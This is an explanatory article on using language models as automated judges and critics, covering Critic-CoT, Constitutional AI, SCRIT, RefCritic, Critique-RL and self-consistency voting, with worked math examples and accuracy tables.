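# Critic-CoT and Self-Consistency as Automated Feedback for Judging AI Outputs

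## How a language model can grade outputs without human labels

Automated feedback means using software instead of a person to grade a language model's outputs during training or testing. The software is usually another language model or a second copy of the same one, and a model in this role is called a judge. A judge's verdict may be a single word ("correct"), a score, or a preference for one of two answers. A judge that writes out the faults it finds, before the verdict or along with it, is called a critic, and its text is called a critique. Critiques often work step by step, like chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer.

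A developer can also get automated feedback without a judge by sampling several answers to one question from the same model and treating agreement among them as a sign that the shared answer is right. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) named this technique self-consistency.

A language model can sometimes grade answers it could not reliably produce, partly because checking can be easier than producing. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI point out that writing a correct change to a program often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is faulty may take only one well-chosen test. A model may also give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, in which case the most common answer across many samples is likely to be correct. The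 size of both effects varies a good deal by task and model, and has to be measured.

### Why developers want automated grades

The most obvious reason to grade with a language model is that it costs less than human labeling. As of 2026, a human judgment of which of two answers is better costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A frontier model makes the same judgment for less than a cent. The gap was narrower a few years ago. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put a human label at $0.67 and a model's at $0.06, though only for comparing summaries of Reddit posts. Among current judges, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) recorded costs between $0.37 and $4.11 per 1,000 items graded. Long outputs can cost far more to grade. In *PaperBench* (2025), a test in which AI agents try to replicate research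 papers, the judge cost about $66 per submission, which was still much cheaper than an expert.

The volume of outputs also makes human grading difficult. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) a day from outside the company, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Some outputs are also hard for people to judge, even with unlimited money. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, called this a fundamental limit on training from human feedback, and trained critics to help people find errors in model-written code.

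Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that affects all of the judge's labels.

Developers use the grades to choose among answers and to prompt revisions. In the method of choosing that Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, one model keeps producing solutions until a judge accepts one. For revision, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had a model write its reasoning as separate steps and then look for the first faulty one. The system then went back to the step before the error and generated a new continuation. When an outside check with access to the correct answers flagged the wrong solutions, this procedure produced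 gains of 15 to 31%. Without that check, it matched or beat methods that rewrite the whole response. Samanta and colleagues attribute much of the poor record of self-correction to the difficulty of noticing that a solution is wrong in the first place.

The last use of a grade is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes many outputs, and a grader gives each one a numerical reward. A training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write outputs like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write outputs like the low-scoring ones. An inaccurate grade does more damage here than in the other two uses, because the model can learn to repeat whatever was wrongly rewarded.

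### The two signals on one problem

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a school math problem. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. The task is to work out how much she makes a day. The answer is $18, since she has nine eggs left to sell.

Suppose a model produces this solution:

1. After breakfast she has 16 − 3 = 13 eggs.
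2. She sells the 13 eggs at $2 each, so she makes $26.

A critic checks the lines in order. Line 1 is correct, but line 2 is wrong because it includes the four eggs used in the muffins among those sold. The critic's verdict is "incorrect", and its critique identifies line 2 as the error, so a revision can keep line 1 and start from line 2. *Critic-CoT*, the subject of the next section, trains a model to do this.

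For the vote, suppose the developer samples five solutions and the final answers are $18, $26, $18, $14 and $18. (The $14 comes from pricing the seven eggs she uses.) The majority answer, meaning the most frequent one even if it has less than half the votes, is $18. The method selects it without examining any of the reasoning. It relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. It also needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it cannot pick a majority answer from five essays on the same topic.

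Both signals can fail on the same problem for the same reason. If the model tends to leave out the muffins, three of the five samples may give $26, which then wins the vote. A critic built from the same model may also leave out the muffins and accept line 2. These are correlated errors, meaning they coincide more often than independent errors would, and drawing more samples does not remove them.

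Researchers also use "self-consistency" to mean agreement among a judge's repeated verdicts on the same solution. If a judge sees the $26 solution five times and accepts it each time, its verdicts agree perfectly, but all five are wrong. A better name for this property is verdict stability, which leaves "self-consistency" for agreement among sampled answers. Agreement among answers compares several independent attempts at the problem, whereas verdict stability shows only that a judge's opinion of one attempt does not depend much on chance. Voting over verdicts can still help if the judge's errors are partly random.

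### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, was the first well-documented large use of a model's own judgments in training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that avoids harmful answers without paying people to label which answers are harmful, so they wrote 16 short principles instead. The method has two stages that use model feedback differently.

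In the first stage, a model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its answer under a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well, which suggests that the critiques contributed little in those cases.

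In the reinforcement learning stage, a feedback model received a prompt, two responses labelled A and B, and a principle, and picked the less harmful response. These preferences became training labels for a preference model, whose scores served as the reward. In the simplest version, the labels were the probabilities that the feedback model gave to each letter, such as 70% for A. These probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that they roughly matched how often the choice was right.

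Bai and colleagues also let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. On a test set of 438 comparisons, this improved accuracy significantly for the larger models. Averaging the probabilities from five sampled chains of thought, an early form of voting over verdicts, added a small further gain. However, the model had usually named the option it preferred by the end of its chain of thought, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1 even when the case was doubtful. Models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses.

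As a crude remedy, the researchers clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20 to 80% helped slightly. A range of 40 to 60% helped more, and they used it for their main results. With that range, a 99% probability for response A becomes 60% in training, so the label still shows which response the judge preferred but almost nothing about how confident it was. The resulting assistant was slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful than the one trained without chain-of-thought labels.

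Too much training against the preference model made the assistant overly harsh with some users and led it to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Lambert credits Constitutional AI with starting the wider field of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and notes that Anthropic still uses the method. Judges that explain their reasoning before they choose are now more common than those that don't.

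### What "without human annotation" can mean

Constitutional AI used no human labels for harmfulness, but it did use 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, 16 principles and some handwritten examples. Claims of working without human labels are common in the literature, and they cover at least four different arrangements.

- Gold answers but no marked steps. An answer key supplies the correct final answer to each problem (the gold answer), and nobody marks the individual lines of a solution. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-CoT*, build their training data "without human annotation" in roughly this sense: a program keeps a critique of a wrong solution only if the revision that follows it reaches the gold answer.
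- Labels from a stronger model. A more capable model writes the critiques or verdicts, and a weaker one learns from them. Zheng and colleagues do this as well, with GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher. Whatever human labelling went into the teacher then reaches the student indirectly.
- Expert labels only at the start. Specialists grade an initial batch of outputs, a model learns to grade from that batch, and the model's own grades take over from there.
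- No outside labels at all. The model's own majority answer stands in for the gold answer during training, which makes it a pseudo-label. If the majority answer is wrong, nothing in the procedure will reveal it.

The original voting method belongs in the last group, since Wang and colleagues trained nothing and used no answer key to pick the winning answer. But their arithmetic prompts contained eight worked solutions written by people. Researchers still need gold answers or expert grades to test whether any of these methods worked. Lambert makes the same point about evaluation in general, that model judges have made scoring cheap but people still have to create the benchmarks and the ground truth.

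### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge that sorts outputs into right and wrong can err by accepting a wrong output (a false acceptance) or flagging a correct one (a false alarm). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts.

A single number is not enough to describe how well a model grades. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), for example, reports counts of how a model built on Llama 3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, judged its own solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

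| | Judge accepted | Judge flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 385 | 0 | 385 |
| Wrong solutions | 100 | 15 | 115 |

The judge's verdict was right in 400 of 500 cases, or 80%, but a judge that accepted every solution would have been right in 77%. The judge accepted 100 of the 115 wrong solutions, a false acceptance rate of 87%.

Precision and recall are the usual way to separate the two kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of a judge's picks that are right, and recall is the share of the outputs it should have picked that it did pick. Papers disagree about which outputs count as picked, so a precision figure is nearly useless unless its convention is stated. Lu and colleagues compute precision over accepted solutions. On the counts above, that gives a precision of 79% (385 of 485) and a recall of 100%, since the judge accepted every correct solution. Zheng and colleagues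 compute precision over flagged solutions, because they are interested in detecting errors. By that convention, the same judge has a precision of 100% (15 of 15) and a recall of 13% (15 of 115). The meaning of "false positive" also changes, from a wrong solution accepted under the first convention to a correct solution flagged under the second.

Which mistake matters more depends on the use. For a code reviewer that leaves comments for human programmers, Trębacz and colleagues write the value of a comment as the following sum:

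P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If catching a real bug early saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes another five through lost trust and distraction, a comment is worth making only if it has more than a 29% chance of being correct. The threshold rises quickly for smaller bugs, and a correct remark about a typo may not be worth anyone's time. So OpenAI tuned its deployed reviewer to raise few false alarms and accepted that it would miss some bugs. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, which is a rough proxy for precision on flagged code because people sometimes ignore good advice and follow bad advice.

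For training rewards, Trębacz and colleagues reverse the priority and want the grader to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms. They also warn against using one grader for both jobs, because a model trained heavily against an over-sensitive grader may pick up cautious, stylised habits that frustrate the people who later read its code.

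## Critic-CoT: training a model to check solutions step by step

In 2024, most systems in which a language model criticised its own work simply prompted the model to review its answer. The model named an error, or failed to, without first going through the solution. Zheng and colleagues thought this worked poorly because the prompts led to snap judgements and developers had rarely trained models to criticise. Critic-CoT instead trains a model to check and repair solutions line by line, as in the duck-egg example. Zheng and colleagues published the final version in July 2025, in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

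Training a critic this way requires many good critiques, which are expensive to write by hand. In Critic-CoT, language models write the critiques, and a program filters them using the answer key.

### The critique format and the five rules

An attempt is a list of steps, s₁ to sₙ, that ends in a predicted answer. A critique labels each step +1 if the critic judges it correct and −1 if the critic judges it wrong. The critic analyses each step, then ends with a fixed sentence saying whether the step is correct, so a program can extract the label. The prompt forbids hedging, such as "partially correct", and judging several steps at once. After the first −1, the model writes a refinement that replaces the attempt from that step onwards and reaches a new final answer.

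The program then compares the attempt, the critique and the refined answer with the gold answer. There are five possible cases:

| Attempt's answer | Critique's labels | Refined answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All +1 | None | Discard the critique and sample another |
| Wrong | Contains −1 | Wrong | Discard both and sample again |
| Wrong | Contains −1 | Right | Keep the critique and the refinement |
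| Right | All +1 | None | Keep the critique |
| Right | Contains −1 | Not needed | Discard the critique and sample another |

The second rule discards some good critiques, because the repair can fail even when the critic has found the real error. The program can't distinguish that case from one in which the critic flagged the wrong step.

One of Zheng and colleagues' examples asks for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, or 8 + 9 + 10. Slightly shortened, the model's attempt goes as follows:

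1. Call the integers x − 1, x and x + 1. Their sum is 3x.
2. We need a cube n³ that equals 3x.
3. Since n³ must be divisible by 3, n must be divisible by 3 as well.
4. The smallest such n is 6, and 6³ = 216.
5. So x = 72, and the answer is 216.

The attempt is wrong, so one of the first three rules applies. If a critique labelled every step +1, the program would discard it. If a critique flagged step 2 and the refinement ended in 54, the program would discard both. The model's actual critique labels steps 1 and 2 as correct and step 3 as incorrect. The refinement goes through the cubes in order (1, 8, 27) and stops at 27, the first one divisible by 3. This matches the gold answer, so the program would keep both the critique and the refinement under the third rule.

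However, the critic rejected step 3, a true statement, for a false reason. Because 3 is prime, it can divide n³ only if it divides n. The real error is in step 4, which omits n = 3. The refinement succeeded because it switched to a simpler method. This example comes from the test set and was not used as training data, but it would have met the rules for inclusion.

A second example has a milder version of the same problem. A lemon tree costs $90 and earns $7.50 a year, so it pays for itself after 12 years and starts to make a profit in year 13. The critic correctly flags the step that gives 12 as the answer, but it explains that the owner starts earning money back in the first year, which is no reason to add a year. The refinement adds one anyway and reaches the gold answer of 13.

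Zheng and colleagues checked samples of the training data by hand to see how often bad critiques passed the rules. They counted a critique of a wrong attempt as valid only if it identified both the first wrong step and the reason it was wrong. By that standard, 86% of these critiques were valid for GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, and 85% for the harder MATH competition problems. So about one in seven gives the student model false information about where the error is or why it is an error. Of the refinements, 96 to 97% were free of mistakes.

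Critiques that accepted a correct answer were valid in 100% of the GSM8K sample and 92% of the MATH sample. The invalid critiques missed a faulty step in a solution that still reached the right answer. Zheng and colleagues separately checked 100 MATH solutions in which GPT-4 Turbo reached the correct answer and found a faulty step in seven.

### Two training stages

In the first stage, the student learns from a stronger model. GPT-4 made too few mistakes on GSM8K to provide enough wrong attempts, so Zheng and colleagues had the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo write ten solutions to each training question. GPT-4 Turbo, the teacher, then criticised each solution, with up to 16 tries to produce a critique that passed the rules. This gave 63,485 examples, including 13,653 about wrong attempts.

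For MATH, the attempts came from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of model-written solutions in which people had labelled the individual steps. The problems were hard enough that the teacher needed help, so its prompt included a reference solution and a hint that there could be a mistake when the attempt was wrong, or a statement that the attempt was correct when it was. GPT-4 Turbo then removed phrases such as "according to the reference", because the student would have no reference solution during testing. This produced 69,775 examples with wrong attempts and only 1,606 with correct ones, an imbalance that may explain a failure described below.

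In the second stage, the student critiques its own solutions. It samples up to five correct and five wrong solutions to each problem and makes up to 16 attempts to write an acceptable critique of each. If every attempt fails, the teacher writes the critique instead, again with hints for MATH. Zheng and colleagues then combine the data from both stages and train the original model on it, starting from its initial weights. They train one critic for GSM8K on 126,362 examples and another for MATH on 188,455.

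Giving the teacher repeated attempts improves the student's training data. If the teacher finds an error in only one of 16 attempts, that successful attempt is still included, and the student trains to produce it on the first try. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that the teacher's accuracy does not necessarily limit the student's.

### Iterative refinement and filtering

The trained model can use its critiques to revise a single answer. It solves the problem, criticises the solution and, if it flags a step, rewrites the solution from that step. It repeats the critique and revision until it accepts a solution. After eight unsuccessful revisions it goes back to the original solution and starts again, up to eight times.

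The other use is to filter solutions before a vote. The model samples many solutions, criticises each one, and discards those with a flagged step. It then picks the most common answer among the rest. Unlike refinement, filtering doesn't require the model to fix anything.

### Results on Llama 3

Zheng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The percentages of problems solved were:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 |
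|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 89.6 | 50.4 |
| Trained model, one answer | 91.7 | 57.6 |
| Trained model with refinement | 93.3 | 57.8 |
| Trained model, vote over 96 answers | 94.8 | 64.6 |
| The same vote after filtering | 95.4 | 66.6 |
| Trained model, vote over 512 answers | not reported | 65.4 |
| The same vote after filtering | not reported | 68.4 |

These scores are now out of date. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's next version, solved 94.5% of GSM8K and 65.7% of MATH500 with one answer per problem and no critic. The differences between the rows are still informative.

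On MATH500, the largest improvement in single answers came from the training itself, without any criticism at test time. Refinement added 1.6 points on GSM8K but only 0.2 on MATH500, or one problem out of 500. It added 0.4 points on the full MATH test of 5,000 problems, using a critic trained on the smaller standard training set.

Filtering did better, raising the accuracy of the vote over 512 answers by three points. Sampling and checking 96 solutions gave 66.6% on MATH500 and took about 61,000 tokens (word pieces) per problem. A vote over 512 unchecked solutions reached only 65.4% and would take about 150,000 tokens, based on the average solution length that Zheng and colleagues report. Refinement took only about 1,400 tokens.

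The round-by-round figures suggest why refinement helped so little on MATH500. After one round, accuracy dropped from 57.6% to 53.4%. The critic had flagged some correct solutions, and only 29% of these still had the right answer after the rewrite. Later rounds undid most of the damage. By the eighth, 63% of the wrongly flagged solutions were right again, but the model had corrected only about a sixth of the wrong solutions it caught. It could often detect a wrong solution without being able to correct it, which is enough for filtering solutions but not for refining them.

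Results outside mathematics were mixed. On AGIEval, which contains standardised exam questions, including law school admission tests, the original model scored 56.6%. The critic trained on GSM8K scored 54.7%, and refinement raised this to 55.6%. Filtering lowered its majority-vote score from 60.7% to 60.3%. The critic trained on MATH scored 59.8%, and refinement raised this to 63.7%, the largest gain from refinement in the paper. Filtering added 0.2 points to its majority-vote score, so refinement helped more than filtering, the reverse of the MATH500 result. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

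On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts, refinement or filtering with either critic added 1.3 to 2.1 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, refinement added 0.7 points, or about one problem.

### The GSM8K verdicts in counts

Zheng and colleagues report that the GSM8K critic's verdicts were right 92.3% of the time. Of the solutions it flagged, 53.3% were actually wrong (precision), and it flagged 58.2% of all the wrong solutions (recall). The paper doesn't give the underlying counts, but they can be worked out by assuming the critic judged the trained model's own first attempts at the 1,319 test problems. At 91.7% accuracy, 110 of those attempts were wrong.

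| | Critic accepted | Critic flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 1,153 | 56 | 1,209 |
| Wrong solutions | 46 | 64 | 110 |

The assumption seems safe because these counts reproduce the reported accuracy and the percentages in the paper's round-by-round results match fractions with denominators of 56 and 64.

A judge that accepted every solution would have been right 91.7% of the time. The critic correctly rejects 64 of the 110 wrong solutions but wrongly rejects 56 correct ones, so it gets eight more verdicts right than that judge out of 1,319. It accepts the other 46 wrong solutions, a false acceptance rate of 42%.

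Refinement still helped, because correct solutions that were wrongly flagged often ended up correct anyway. By the last round, the model had repaired 32 of the 64 errors it caught and spoiled only 11 of the 56 correct solutions it flagged. The net gain of 21 problems accounts for the 1.6-point improvement. The critic was more useful as a judge on MATH500, where far more of the attempts were wrong. Its verdicts were right 72.2% of the time, while accepting every solution would have been right 57.6% of the time.

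### What the written analysis adds

Zheng and colleagues trained two simpler critics to find out whether the written analysis matters. One labeled each step with no explanation, and the other gave a single label for the whole solution.

| | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | GSM8K accuracy | MATH500 precision | MATH500 recall | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per solution | 95.5 | 28.9 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
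| One label per step | 67.9 | 22.8 | 89.5 | 80.2 | 35.9 | 63.8 |
| Written analysis with labels | 53.3 | 58.2 | 92.3 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 72.2 |

The critic that writes out its analysis catches at least about twice as many errors as the one that gives only a single label, but a larger share of its flags are false alarms. A developer who wants flags to be almost always correct might prefer the single-label critic.

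The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret because each critic also solves problems, and the full critic, which was trained on written analyses, solves more of them. If each critic judged its own solutions, the full critic had fewer errors to find. The model trained on step labels solved 88.0% of GSM8K, so its verdicts were 1.5 points more accurate than accepting every solution, compared with 0.6 points for the full critic. On MATH500, the margins were 13.4 points for the step-label model and 14.6 for the full critic. Most of the apparent gain in accuracy therefore comes from better solutions, while the higher recall is a real change in how the critic judges.

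An explanation can also help the model correct an error. In one example, the model had to find the eighth term of a geometric sequence and got everything right except the last step, where it simplified 273,375/703,125 incorrectly. The full critic factorised both numbers, showed that the solution had divided by a number that was not a common factor, and reached the right answer, 243/625. The step-label critic flagged a correct step. The single-label critic could indicate only that there was an error somewhere, so the model started again from the beginning. Both attempts ended in wrong answers.

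### When catching more errors makes refinement worse

One ablation (a version trained with a part removed) used only the first-stage data. On MATH500, this critic caught 93.7% of wrong solutions, compared with 73.7% for the final critic. But when the model revised its answers using these critiques, accuracy fell from 53.2% to 41.2%. Filtering answers with this critic also lowered the accuracy of the vote over 96 answers, from 63.4% to 63.0%.

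More than a third of this critic's flags were false alarms, and each one sent a correct solution to be rewritten. The training data probably contributed. In the first stage, 98% of the MATH examples contained an error, so the model saw very few solutions it should accept. The second stage raised the share of correct attempts to 28%. Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

F1, the usual summary score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It was 76.5 for the first-stage critic and 69.7 for the final one. A developer who chose between them on F1 would have picked the first-stage critic, which caused a 12-point drop when it was used.

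Training only on refinements also hurt accuracy when the model had to check itself. Its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 55.4% to 49.8% on MATH500, which is consistent with the generally poor results of self-correction without training. A model trained only on critiques gained three points from refinement on MATH500, but it started lower and finished at 55.8%.

### How much supervision remains

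The training set was built "without human annotation" in the sense that no one wrote or graded critiques for it, but it still relied on a good deal of outside help. It used gold answers, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, reference solutions shown to the teacher for MATH, and human step labels that separated the correct PRM800K attempts from the wrong ones.

The answer key also limits where the method applies. Zheng and colleagues use it only for reasoning problems where a program can check the final answer, and leave other tasks to future work. This excludes essays, most advice, and mathematical proofs. DeepSeek later trained critics for proofs with a different method.

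Another concern is that Llama may have improved only by imitating GPT-4 Turbo. To test this, Zheng and colleagues trained the same Llama model on one correct GPT-4 Turbo solution per problem. That model scored 90.7% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH500, compared with 91.7% and 57.6% for a single answer from the Critic-CoT model. Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's solutions in this way therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement.

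The comparison is inconclusive, though, because one solution per problem is a much smaller dataset than the ones used for Critic-CoT, and the skill of criticising may itself have come from the teacher. The ablations also show that training on refinements alone raised single-answer accuracy on MATH500 by 5 points, from 50.4 to 55.4%, compared with 2.4 points for critiques alone and 7.2 for the full method. Many of those refinements were corrected solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo, some with access to a reference solution. These results give some support to Zheng and colleagues' view that learning to criticise makes a model better at solving problems, but the corrected solutions seem to have helped more.

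### SCRIT: a reference solution in place of the teacher

If critiques have to come from a stronger model, the method can't improve the strongest model available. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this dependence with a system called SCRIT. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, write the critiques and then trained the same model on them.

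A model asked to criticise a hard solution unaided tends to approve it, which Tang and colleagues call "rubber-stamping". So while SCRIT is generating training data, the model first sees a different, correct solution to the same problem. It works in four stages:

1. It analyses the correct solution and notes the key ideas and likely pitfalls.
2. It checks the other solution step by step and stops at the first error.
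3. It gives a verdict and the number of the wrong step, if there is one.
4. It writes a corrected solution.

The model then judges its own correction without the reference solution, and the critique is kept only if the model finds no error in the correction. Critic-CoT instead requires the refined answer to match the gold answer. During training and testing, the model receives only the problem and the solution to be judged.

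Tang and colleagues began with 452,000 problems and had seven models attempt them. They kept only problems with at least one correct and one wrong solution and capped the number of solutions from each model, which left 665,000 solutions. About half of the critiques (342,000) passed the self-check. The pass rate was 91.8% for GSM8K problems but 27.1% for olympiad problems, so the remaining data is skewed towards easier problems. After balancing correct and wrong solutions, they trained on 170,000 examples.

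The test measured whether the model could criticise a solution and then produce the right answer, with scores averaged over eight sets of mathematics and science questions. The table includes OpenAI's o1-mini for comparison.

| Solutions to criticise | Before SCRIT | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Half correct, half wrong | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
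| Written by the original Qwen model | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |

The gain shrinks as the test gets closer to self-correction. A test with only wrong solutions doesn't measure whether the critic leaves correct ones unchanged. On the original model's own solutions, the score improved by 1.2 points. Most of that came from one set of science and technology questions, where the score rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. Across the five mathematics sets, the average gain was about 0.2 points, and the score on MATH fell by 1.1 points. Critic-CoT's refinement had much the same difficulty on MATH500.

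Tang and colleagues also tested whether the critic could find the first wrong step. They had noticed that critics sometimes named the right step but misunderstood the error, so they counted an error as found only if the correction also reached the right answer. But they allowed the named step to be off by one. SCRIT raised the F1 score (here the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong and correct solutions) from 37.8 to 45.0, still well below o1-mini's 58.9.

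Training on critiques written without a reference solution levelled off at an F1 of 38.7, compared with 45.1 for critiques of the same problems and solutions written with one. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 examples, removing the self-check lowered F1 by three points.

Tang and colleagues say the cycle runs "without any external supervision", which is too strong. SCRIT does not need a stronger model to write critiques, but it depends on other models for its reference solutions and for part of the answer key used to determine which solutions are correct. The reference solutions came from the seven solving models, several of them specialised for mathematics. Because the original dataset contained errors, the researchers had a specialised mathematics model solve the problems again, and they accepted an answer when a separate scoring model rated the solution highly enough. When people checked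 100 of these answers, about 85% were right.

### Rewarding a critic for useful feedback

Critic-CoT and SCRIT both train a student model to imitate critiques that passed a filter. In *RefCritic*, which shares several authors with *Critic-CoT*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that training by imitation can improve a critic's verdicts without making its advice much more useful. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model and tested it on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American math competition. The accuracy of its verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the accuracy of solutions after refinement rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%.

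The solver was right only 14.4% of the time, so if the test solutions were typical, a critic that rejected everything would have scored about 86%, which is higher than even the 80.6%. The researchers also found that correct verdicts often rested on superficial or faulty reasoning, and that many critiques located an error without saying how to fix it.

They addressed this with reinforcement learning that used two rewards. The critic gets one point for a correct verdict. When it correctly flags a wrong solution, the solver writes eight refinements, and the critic receives a second reward equal to the fraction that reach the gold answer. Training with only the verdict reward brought accuracy after refinement to 18.5%. Further training with both rewards raised it to 21.2%, compared with 19.6% for the same amount of further training with the verdict reward alone.

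Rewarding only the final outcome also causes problems. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen critics without a stronger teacher and used a separate solver to revise the answers. When the reward was simply whether the revised answer was correct, the critic learned to leave correct answers alone but corrected few wrong ones. A second version of the reward gave a full point for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic then pushed for too many changes, which led the solver to abandon correct answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of solution, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

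Xi and colleagues therefore began by rewarding only correct verdicts. In a second stage, they rewarded successful refinements, kept a smaller reward for correct verdicts, and added a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the solver scored 45.7% alone, 51.8% with a critic trained by imitation, and 58.4% with Critique-RL. Verdict accuracy rose from 67.6% with imitation to 85.2% with Critique-RL. With a 3-billion-parameter model, dropping the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage cut verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7% and accuracy after refinement from 48.6% to 47.3%. Critique-RL uses gold answers to calculate both rewards during training but doesn't need them afterward.

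## Self-consistency: treating agreement among sampled answers as evidence

The critics in the previous section learned from gold answers, a stronger model, or both. Self-consistency involves no training, so it needs neither. Wang and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word and so produces a single solution.

### How the vote works

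The procedure has four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, followed by the question.
2. Sample several solutions, with enough randomness in the choice of words that the solutions differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution, usually whatever follows "The answer is", and discard the reasoning.
4. Return the most frequent answer.

If the m samples end in the answers a₁ to aₘ, the rule is:

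selected answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The argmax picks the answer with the highest count. In the duck-egg example, $18 has three votes, while $26 and $14 have one each.

Another of Wang and colleagues' examples shows why different solutions can be informative. Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles, and stops again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, the model left out the second stop and answered 60 − 20 = 40. One sampled solution subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both gave the correct answer, 25.

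On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of problems with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. The gain was much smaller for UL2, a weak model with 20 billion parameters, which went from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero with or without voting. A vote can only select an answer that the model sometimes produces. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples usually gave most of the benefit. Newer models solve almost all of GSM8K with one answer, so the PaLM result is now mainly of historical interest.

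They also tried weighting each solution by the probability the model assigned it. This made no difference on GSM8K (74.1%), because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions. Weighting has helped little with newer models either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain count.

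A plain count ignores second choices. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) give an example in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* in which option A gets two of four votes and B and C get one each. A wins, even though two of the responses rank it last and all four rank B first or second. They asked models to rank the candidate answers, then counted the rankings with methods from real elections. With a small Llama model, average accuracy on six datasets rose from 62.5% to between 64.7% and 65.8%, depending on the counting method. Some of that gain may come from the prompt, which makes the model compare all the options before it answers.

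### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample has an independent 60% chance of being right. A vote over five samples is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each sample has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 32%. Larger votes push both results further from where they started:

| One sample | Vote over 5 | Vote over 25 | Vote over 101 |
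|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

The independence assumption is reasonable here because each sample is a separate random draw from the same model with the same prompt. But every draw has the same chance of getting this question right, and taking more samples doesn't change that chance.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time. If the other 60% is spread evenly over 12 wrong answers, each gets 5%, and the correct answer wins easily. But if one wrong answer gets 45% and the other 15% is scattered among other answers, a vote over 40 samples returns the correct answer about 37% of the time, slightly less often than a single sample, and a vote over 1,000 samples returns it about 4% of the time.

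A vote over many samples selects the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is true. As the number of samples grows, accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the modal ceiling. How fast this happens depends on the gap between the two leading answers. According to a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), halving the gap requires about four times as many samples for the same guarantee.

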